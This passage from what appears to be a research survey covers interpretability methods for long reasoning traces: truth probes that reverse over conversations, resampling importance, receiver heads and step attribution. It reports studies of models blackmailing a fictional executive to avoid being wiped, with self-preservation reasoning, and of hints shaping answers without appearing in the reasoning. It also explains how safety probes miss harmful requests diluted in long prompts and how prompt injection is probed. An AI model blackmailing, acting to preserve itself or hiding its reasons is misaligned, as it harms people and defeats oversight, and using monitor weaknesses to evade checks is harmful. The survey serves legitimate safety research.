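Luo and colleagues then tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent retrieves. They replayed agent transcripts through Gemma 2 2B, trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage, and applied them unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast or standard features fell toward chance, while probes on slow features performed better. Steering along the slow features also had the largest effect on Gemma's answer when it was asked whether an injection had occurred. Gemma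 was monitoring the agent from outside, so these results do not show what the agent itself retained.

The design's memory is short compared with an agent's context. Even at the maximum decay factor of 0.999 per token, a single activation loses half its strength in 693 tokens, and almost nothing remains after 50,000. A feature can stay active that long only if later text keeps reactivating it. The training sequences are also only 256 tokens long, so they provide no direct evidence about longer spans.

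### A factuality direction that reverses

Both methods assume that a feature's direction means the same thing throughout the text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They added yes/no questions to a conversation, each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer token to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their measure, the *margin*, is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the incorrect one, summed over questions. A negative margin means the probe scores incorrect answers higher overall.

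A probe trained without any preceding conversation failed after the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it only two examples of reversed answers. The margin on basic science questions turned negative, and the model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples, labeled with the true answers, to the training data for all later experiments.

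They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for generic facts but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. The chakra case is clearer because the right answers about machine consciousness are in dispute.

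The pattern was similar when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the scores swung back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories on comparable themes had much less effect. The number of tokens therefore doesn't cause the reversal, which can happen within a few turns, though a long run offers more chances for it. The shift was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B, so larger models may be more prone to it, but the experiments covered only a handful of conversations.

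The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers found a second direction, at the token before the answer. Adding it to the activations in an empty context made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely, so a direction that works late in one conversation may not work late in another.

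### Did the representation change, or was the probe mislabeled?

One explanation is that the model changed how it represents these claims, so that false statements about chakras moved to the "true" side of a genuine factuality direction. Another is that the direction never represented factuality, only something that usually goes with it, such as what the current speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day still believes the truth, so a probe for the speaker's beliefs would pass the opposite-day test but reverse when the speaker is a mystic who believes in chakras.

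Probes can reverse even without a conversation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. When the statements contained "not", the probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair, so they had evidently learned something other than truth. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

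Role-play does not always move a truth probe, either. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. A system prompt made the model adopt the identity in every test but barely changed the truth probe scores. Even fine-tuning on in-character answers moved the scores for the period's false beliefs only 5% of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones. This counts against the idea that playing a believer is enough to rewrite the representation. It also fits poorly with the idea that truth probes simply follow the speaker's beliefs, though falsehoods the character would have accepted did score higher than other falsehoods on the same topics.

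In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared "truth vectors" computed with and without supporting text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one. The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in middle layers, and they differed more when the text contradicted the model's prior knowledge. These differences could reflect a change in how the model represents truth or in how it represents the instruction, because the true and false completions came from instructions to support or refute the statement. The angle between the vectors cannot distinguish these explanations, since swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle unchanged.

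Telling the explanations apart requires examples in which the true answer and the prescribed answer differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true and prescribed answers are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true answer must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

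In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reward to play this game, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on rival trials, but a new probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, and the near-zero score was not evidence that the model had inverted it or stopped representing it. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy.

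For a conversation, the corresponding test would be to train one probe on questions from both the beginning and a later point, then score it on new questions. The training questions would need to include topics on which the role calls for a false answer. If a single direction ranks answers correctly at both points, the original probe was measuring something other than truth. If each point needs its own probe, the representation of truth has moved. Lampinen and colleagues trained only on generic questions, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Jayabahu did not retain the new probe's scores on ally trials, so even the game does not show that one direction works in both settings.

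### Checking a probe on a long run

The most basic check is to test the probe, unchanged, on labeled examples from as late in a run as anyone will use it. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes trained on three-line summaries of conversations performed near chance on the full conversations, even though the information was readable there. The late examples should include cases where the true answer differs from the one the conversation suggests. Without them, a probe can pass every test while measuring the suggested answer instead of the true one.

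Retraining the probe at every stage can create the appearance of drift. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under the same system prompt, one trained for that prompt and one carried over from another. Both were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. Carrying a probe over is not always safer, since in a task where the model had to work out the bit, a carried-over probe fell to 0.282 while a retrained one reached 1.000. Reporting both results shows whether an apparent change depends on which probe is used.

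A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the context it reads the activation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes worked on short conversations that ended with a falsehood but did poorly when more conversation followed it. Ending each conversation with the same request to look for lies restored much of the accuracy, and even an unrelated request to count letters helped somewhat.

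Finally, a probe can fail because of how a program combines the probe's scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test the probes on long prompts, they attached short requests to whole code repositories. The harmless prompts made this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, long |
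|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a 200-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets about 0.02% of the weight, so the probe can miss it even if its direction works perfectly at every token. Using the highest token score avoids this, but any single harmless token can then trigger a false alarm. Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues got similar overall accuracy from training on short prompts by using the highest average over a ten-token window.

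Anyone using a probe therefore has to fix its threshold in advance, then measure missed cases and false alarms at each context length. If the agent compacts its context, the probe needs a further test on the compacted version, because a summary has replaced the kind of text on which the probe passed its earlier tests.

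## Finding the steps that matter by resampling the reasoning

*Resampling* tests whether a trace would have ended differently if the model had written something else. Researchers cut the trace at a chosen point and have the model continue from there many times. Each continuation is a *rollout*, and the share of rollouts that reach each answer estimates how likely the model was to give that answer at that point. The method treats the original trace as one draw from a distribution. It requires only the ability to make the model continue a given text, not access to activations.

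### Three measures of importance

Bogdan and colleagues define three measures of how much a sentence matters. All of them compare two distributions over final answers, P and Q, using the KL divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to answers that are common under P. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

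To measure a sentence's *forced-answer importance*, the researchers stop the trace after that sentence, append words that make the model state its final answer immediately, and repeat this 100 times. They then compare these answers with those they get by stopping just before the sentence.

*Resampling importance* uses two sets of rollouts in which the model finishes its reasoning. For sentence Sᵢ, one set starts just before Sᵢ, so the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. The other set keeps Sᵢ and starts just after it.

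*Counterfactual importance* adds a filter, because Tᵢ often repeats Sᵢ in other words, and a rollout like that reveals little about what would happen without Sᵢ. The measure keeps only the rollouts in which Tᵢ has a different meaning:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where A′ is the final answer after a replacement and A the final answer when Sᵢ stays. To compare meanings, a small language model turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences in the data.

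One problem in the study is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110), so the correct answer is 19. The model's reasoning initially heads toward 20. At sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal. It gets 419,430 and uses that to work out that the number has 19 binary digits.

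Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of rollouts end in 20 and 20% in 19 when the model replaces sentence 13 with something different, and that the shares are 30% and 70% when the sentence stays. Its counterfactual importance is then

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53 nats.

Now suppose half the replacement sentences reword the same conversion and also lead to a 30/70 split. Without the filter, the rollouts with replacement sentences would split 55/45 and the score would drop to 0.13 nats. For comparison, two sets of 100 rollouts from the same 50/50 distribution differ by about 0.01 nats by chance.

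The filter has its own problems. Its threshold is the median, so half of all pairs count as different, however similar they are. Sentence vectors may also reflect the topic more than the claim, in which case "the answer is 19" and "the answer is 20" would count as the same. And when the context largely determines the next sentence, few different replacements remain. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. Calculations are among the sentences with the fewest different replacements, so their scores are among the noisiest.

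### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts, because resampling can't show which sentences matter when every rollout gives the same answer. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences per trace, and ran 100 rollouts at every sentence. Another language model labeled each sentence by its function, such as making a plan, recalling a fact or calculating.

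Calculations scored highest under forced answers. Sentences that make plans or express uncertainty, including those in which the model backtracks, scored highest on counterfactual importance, above calculations and recalled facts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same problems.

The two rankings differ because forced answering makes the model answer right after the cut, while resampling lets it continue reasoning. A model that must answer immediately after deciding to convert 66666 to decimal has not converted anything yet, so its answers improve only as it writes out the calculation. A model that may continue will almost always carry out the calculation it has just decided on. Its distribution over answers therefore shifts at the decision and hardly moves during the calculation, so the calculation may have a low counterfactual score even if it is indispensable. Forced answers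 measure what the model can already conclude from the text, while resampling measures how far the text has settled what the model will conclude. In the base-16 trace, accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13 under resampling, but forced answers showed no such rise.

These averages come from only 20 traces, and later work partly disagrees with them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, in reasoning mode. In correct traces, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most likely to change the outcome. Their measure was also different, but the model's size could plausibly explain the disagreement. If a model often makes arithmetic mistakes, the trace can go right or wrong at each calculation.

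The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects later ones. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or a close paraphrase, appears when an earlier sentence is kept with how often it appears when the model replaces that sentence. In one trace, the model was counting the digits in a book's page numbers. The calculation "187 − 98 = 89" raised the probability of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. The remark raised the probability of five later checks by 0.25 to 0.32.

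These numbers measure total effects. The remark may have prompted a late check directly or only through an earlier check, and rollouts cannot distinguish these cases. They also don't show what inside the network carries the influence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore combine resampling with two methods that examine or block attention between sentences.

### Single tokens that change the answer

A sentence can contain several decisions. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had earlier resampled individual tokens. They first generated an answer to a question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they substituted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 completions from each. They then used a statistical model to look for points where the distribution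 over answers changed abruptly.

The analysis covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At least one abrupt change occurred in 63% of responses to a task that involved joining the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of responses to four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, 7% of short stories, and none of the responses to a task that involved tracking coin flips. One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara instead. From then on, nearly every completion ended in the wrong answer. Some decisive tokens looked trivial. In one word problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

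Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a new sample would reach the end of a response without taking any alternative that greatly shifted the answers. For a question with two possible answers, their threshold amounts to a shift of 42 percentage points. The average chance of avoiding all such shifts was only 13% to 33%, depending on the task. Part of this instability may come from the estimates. Thirty completions is a small sample, and the researchers weighted each completion by its probability even though they had already sampled completions in proportion to it. This gives the most likely completions too much influence, so a few of them could produce an apparent jump.

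### Direction and necessity

A KL score doesn't show the direction of a change. If sentence 13 had moved the answers away from 19 by the same amount, from 20/80 to 70/30, it would still have scored 0.53. The score also responds to changes among wrong answers. If a sentence leaves accuracy at 50% but changes the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, it scores 0.42 nats.

Du and colleagues raise both objections and propose a measure from reinforcement learning called the *advantage*, which is the probability of reaching a chosen answer with the step in place minus the probability just before the step. They don't filter by meaning, which avoids the problem of too few different replacements. With the invented figures above, the advantage of sentence 13 for the answer 19 is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25.

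One study ran 50 rollouts at every step of Qwen3 models' solutions to mathematics problems. It counted a step as consequential if the step changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8% of steps qualified with reasoning mode off, and a smaller share qualified with it on.

The wording of a step was a poor guide to its effect. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and nothing changed. Later it wrote, in similar words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led the model to a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models did poorly when asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Training them for the task helped a lot on solutions that ended in a wrong answer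 and much less on correct ones.

A step can be necessary and still have no advantage. A strong model may need the value of every part of a logical expression to evaluate it, but if it always gets those values right, no single step changes its chance of success. Du and colleagues give this example, and it weakens one of their conclusions. With the reasoning mode on, the share of traces in which the correct answer was likely from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But a high probability at the start shows only that the model will reliably reach the answer, perhaps through reasoning it needs.

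### When a removed idea returns

Replacing a sentence may not remove its idea, since the model can write the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues studied this in a simulated blackmail scenario. The model acts as an email agent at a fictional company and learns from its inbox that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model at 5 p.m. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts at each sentence.

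They measured a sentence's *resilience* by removing its idea repeatedly:

1. Resample the trace from the sentence onward.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, resample again from that point. Otherwise stop.

The number of rounds in which the idea reappears is its resilience. A stricter version of counterfactual importance, which they call counterfactual++, uses only rollouts from which the idea has disappeared entirely:

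importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove and usually disappeared within one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Adding such sentences to a trace also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences about planning the blackmail kept reappearing for longer, and removing them completely had larger effects. Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence had scored about the same.

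The result for plans partly follows from how the effect is measured, since the measure requires the plan to be absent, and a trace that never proposes threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can commit blackmail without mentioning its survival. But the experiment only tests the effect of sentences that state this motive. The emails still describe the planned wipe, and a model could act to prevent it without writing that this is its aim. Macar and colleagues similarly describe the result as a null finding that does not settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

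### Handwritten and resampled text

Earlier studies often edited a trace by hand to test whether it matters. Such an edit is *off-policy* because the model might never have written the new text at that point. Text that the model samples from the preceding context is *on-policy*. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

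Off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or, in a second scenario, to whistleblowing. Sampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The researchers also checked what happened immediately after each insertion:

| Scenario | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, sampled | Plan changed, handwritten | Plan changed, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
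| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as sampled ones. Since the final outcome barely changed, the models must often have returned to blackmail later. A researcher who looked only at the next few lines would have overestimated the effect of the edit. In mathematics, by contrast, the models ignored sampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, so on-policy text does not have an advantage in every kind of reasoning.

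Sampled sentences may be more effective because they respond to the idea just before them, rather than because they were sampled. "However, that's speculative" is one example. The handwritten sentences were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A handwritten sentence that addressed the same idea might work equally well, but the experiment did not test this.

### How a hint influences an answer without appearing in the reasoning

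A model's answer can depend on something its trace never mentions. To see how, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they selected a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then, for every i, they copied the first i sentences of the trace into a prompt without the hint and ran 100 rollouts. This resembles activation patching, but it transfers text between runs instead of activations.

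The more of the trace Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual, and the conference version of the paper describes the hint's influence as cumulative, with no single pivotal step. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*, a series of slightly biased choices about which facts to recall and when to backtrack.

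Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose traces that end in the hinted answer, and a model given nearly all of such a trace will reach that answer. The gradual shape of the increase is more informative because it counts against the idea that a single false step causes the whole increase. Showing that this shape is specific to hints would require comparing these traces with unhinted traces that reach the same wrong answer.

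Du and colleagues left the hint in place and got very different results. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, 58% of traces without a hint had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of traces with a hint. When the hint is in the prompt, it influences every rollout, and the answer is often almost certain from the start, so no sentence appears to matter. Moving the trace to a prompt without the hint shows how much the sentences influence the answer by themselves.

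Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less compute to study bias in hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose resumes were identical except for the name. For each resume and name, the researchers generated 500 traces, ran a single rollout from each sentence and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. In one case, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the share of positive decisions by 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the average gap between stereotypically Black female and White male names, even though the model almost never mentioned race or gender.

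### Following the answers through a whole trace

Importance scores describe one step at a time. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, follow the whole sequence of distributions p₀, p₁, …, p_K, where pₖ(a) is the probability that the model will finally answer a, given the first k tokens of its reasoning. They summarize the sequence with four kinds of measure:

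- *Exploration* is the effective number of answers still in play, exp(−Σₐ pₖ(a) ln pₖ(a)). It equals 2 for an even split between two answers.
- *Revision* counts how often the leading answer changes and how often an earlier leader returns.
- *Motion* adds up the changes between successive distributions, ½ Σₐ |pₖ₊₁(a) − pₖ(a)|.
- *Commitment* is the point after which one answer keeps at least 80% of the probability until the end.

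Earlier work often tracked only the entropy of the answers, which measures uncertainty but not which answer is ahead. A 90/10 split has the same entropy as a 10/90 split. The full trajectory of the answer distribution can show whether the correct answer led throughout a successful trace or took the lead only after a bad start. In a failed trace, it can show whether the correct answer never led, or led before further reasoning moved the model away from it.

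Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied this to 16 open-weight models and four sets of mathematics and science questions, sampling 16 rollouts at every sixteenth token. Models with similar accuracy often succeeded and failed in different ways. Instruction-tuned models considered fewer answers and committed earlier than the base models they came from. On every measure, however, traces from the same model on the same task varied more than the averages did across models or tasks.

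Sampling noise contributes to that variation. Even if two answers stay equally likely, the share of rollouts giving each answer will differ by 14 percentage points on average between two sets of 16. The motion measure counts this difference as movement, and the leading answer may appear to switch repeatedly. The traces were also short, at no more than 600 tokens, and only one of the 16 models was trained specifically for long reasoning. The study provides a good vocabulary for describing traces, but its figures may not apply to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

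In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for commitment without rollouts by reading the probability of the answer at the end of each step. In several families of reasoning models, this probability typically jumped to a high, stable value well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened the traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. These jumps are compatible with the gradual changes found with rollouts. A reading of the current answer, like a forced answer, may jump only when the model completes a calculation, even if earlier sentences had already made the result very likely.

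### Predicting importance without rollouts

The main obstacle to resampling is the amount of compute it takes. An average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study is 4,208 tokens long and needs about 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout generates half the trace on average, analyzing it takes some 30 million tokens. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues point out that the compute grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more cutting points and longer continuations. Even with their smaller samples, a 50,000-token run would require about 1.25 billion tokens. Agents are harder to resample because every rollout also needs its own copy of the files and programs as they were at the cut.

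Several groups have therefore tried to predict each step's importance from the model's activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper at ICML 2026, reports that small probes can predict resampling-based importance scores with a tiny fraction of the compute. It argues that this suggests the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation. That inference is weak, because a probe could succeed just by recognizing the type of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier that identified sentence types from activations fairly well, and plans have higher importance scores than calculations on average. A more demanding test would be whether a probe can tell important plans from unimportant ones.

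Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, define importance differently. They delete as many steps as they can while the rest still leads to the correct answer and remains plausible text for the model, and they count the steps left over as important. A probe on a step's activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, before the model had written anything that used the step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, reached at most 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on labeled examples and Gemini was given none.

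Nikankin and colleagues found that their probes for importance worked equally well on the activations of a different model that was given only the text of the trace. The information must therefore have been in the text, and the activations only made it easier to extract. This counts against their conclusion that activations contain information about importance that the text lacks. It also makes it doubtful that the probe detects a model's representation of its own reasoning.

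*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) takes a third approach and estimates a step's contribution from how much an intervention changes the model's confidence in its answer. These methods do not all measure the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues could not delete 18% to 31% of the steps they examined, while fewer than 2% were consequential by Du and colleagues' standard. A probe for consequential steps would need to be very accurate if they are that rare. If 2% of steps mattered, and the probe correctly classified 80% of those steps and 80% of the others, about 12 of every 13 steps it flagged would be false alarms. Such a probe could still save most of the computation by showing researchers where to run their rollouts.

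## Tracing influence through generated tokens

Resampling shows how much a sentence changes the outcome, but it takes thousands of rollouts and does not reveal the intermediate steps through which it does so. Other methods use less compute. They leave the trace as the model wrote it and estimate how much each part depended on earlier parts. Some then combine these estimates along chains of dependence to trace an answer back to the prompt.

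Gradients alone cannot trace influence through generated tokens because they do not pass through sampling. A very small change in the model's probabilities either leaves the sampled token unchanged or swaps it for a different one. Researchers instead run the model over the finished text and treat each generated token or sentence as a node. Within that pass, they can use gradients, attention weights or deletions to measure how a step depends on earlier text. To trace influence further back, they repeat the analysis on an earlier generated step.

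### Direct and indirect influence

An earlier step has *direct* influence on a later one if the model reads the earlier step while writing the later one, and *indirect* influence if the earlier step shaped the steps in between. Suppose a prompt has two parts, P1 and P2, and the model writes step A, then step B, then an answer. An attribution method estimates that 0.8 of the direct influence on A comes from P1 and 0.2 from P2. For B, the shares are 0.9 from A and 0.1 from P2. For the answer, they are 0.5 from B, 0.3 from A and 0.2 from P2.

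Direct attribution looks only at the answer's own shares, so P2 gets 0.2 and P1 gets nothing. To include indirect influence, one multiplies the shares along every path from the prompt to the answer:

| Path to the answer | From P1 | From P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.20 |
| Through A | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Through B | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Through A, then B | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
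| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 |

P1 turns out to be the larger source. For a long trace, let W be the matrix whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the share that step i draws on step j. The sum over all paths is then

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because no step can draw on a later one.

Multiplying shares assumes that a step passes on everything it received in the same proportions. Suppose A records a price from P1 and a date from P2, and B copies only the date. P1 had no influence on B, but the calculation still assigns it a share of 0.36 through B. Using smaller nodes reduces this problem because a single token can carry less unrelated information than a sentence.

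### Receiver heads

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel; R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 40 per layer. Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between tokens for each pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, counting only pairs at least four sentences apart.

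Bogdan and colleagues ranked the heads by the *kurtosis* of these values, which is the average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴. The fourth power lets a few extreme values dominate. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while a head that gave all its attention to one of 100 sentences would have a kurtosis of 98. They call the highest-ranked heads *receiver heads* and score each sentence by the average attention it gets from the top 16. The method needs only the attention weights from one forward pass.

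A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so it is a fairly stable property of the head. The top 16 heads also attended to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so much of that agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks received the most attention, and calculations received very little. However, checks scored low on counterfactual importance, so a sentence can receive a lot of attention and have little effect on the answer.

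To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 mathematics problems fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. When they disabled 256 heads, the gap between the two conditions was four points, well within the margin of error. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others, but the difference became clear only when more than a quarter of the model's heads were disabled. The sentence scores also depend on position, because attention is split among more sentences late in a trace.

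### Suppressing attention to a sentence

Attention weights show where a head gathered information, but not whether that information affected the model's predictions. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also blocked attention from all later tokens to one sentence, in every layer and head, and ran the model over the unchanged text. For each later token, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block, then averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence gives a matrix of effects between sentences. For a trace of average length, this method requires the model to read about 600,000 tokens, while resampling requires it to generate roughly 30 million.

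In the problem about the base-16 number 66666, the matrix shows a chain of self-correction. In sentence 12, the model proposes checking its first answer of 20 digits. That sentence has a strong effect on sentence 43, where the conversion gives 19, and on sentence 66, where the model notes that leading zeros don't count. A separate link connects the calculation of 419,430 to later sentences in which the model proposes verifying that value and then confirms it.

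These effects are only partly direct, although Bogdan and colleagues describe them as direct. The words between the suppressed sentence and a later one stay the same, but the network recomputes the vectors at those words without the suppressed sentence and uses them to process the later one. The measure therefore includes influence that travels through the cached keys and values of the sentences in between. It leaves out only the influence that would have changed their wording.

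### How far these measures agree with resampling

Bogdan and colleagues compared both measures with a resampling measure of how each sentence affects whether later sentences appear. They calculated a rank correlation for each of 20 traces and averaged the correlations.

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
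| Suppression and resampling, all pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, under five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 traces for receiver heads and 19 for suppression, so there is a real relationship. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations for suppression substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. But for roughly bell-shaped data, two measures with a rank correlation of 0.2 put a random pair of items in the same order about 57% of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.34 do so about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

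Noise could explain some of the gap, but only severe noise would make a true correlation of 0.6 appear as 0.2. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, so that product would have to be about 0.11. Splitting the rollouts into two halves and correlating the scores from each would show how reliable the resampling scores are.

A better explanation for the low correlations is that the two methods measure different things. Suppression keeps the later words fixed, while resampling lets them change, so the two could correlate weakly even if both were perfectly accurate. The correlations therefore provide little evidence that suppression is accurate. Distance may also inflate them. If nearby sentences affect each other more under both measures, the measures will correlate even if they disagree about which of several equally distant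 sentences matters. A fairer test would compare only pairs the same distance apart.

These results show a weak shared signal that falls well short of agreement. Suppression may still help researchers decide where to run rollouts, but it cannot replace them.

### Deleting steps and fitting equations

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete steps from the text instead of masking them. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the model's output into units, such as sentences, and describes each output unit yₜ with a linear equation:

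average log-probability of yₜ = γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ·[xₛ present] + Σᵤ βᵤₜ·[yᵤ present],

where the xₛ are prompt units, the yᵤ are earlier output units, and each bracket is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if not. AttriCoT deletes each unit once, runs the model over what remains, and estimates the coefficients by regression. It needs one forward pass per unit and access to the output probabilities, and it returns a score for every pair of units.

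The regression adds little in this default version. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient equals the drop in log-probability when its unit is deleted. The regression matters more in a second version, which also deletes random pairs of units and needs twice as many passes.

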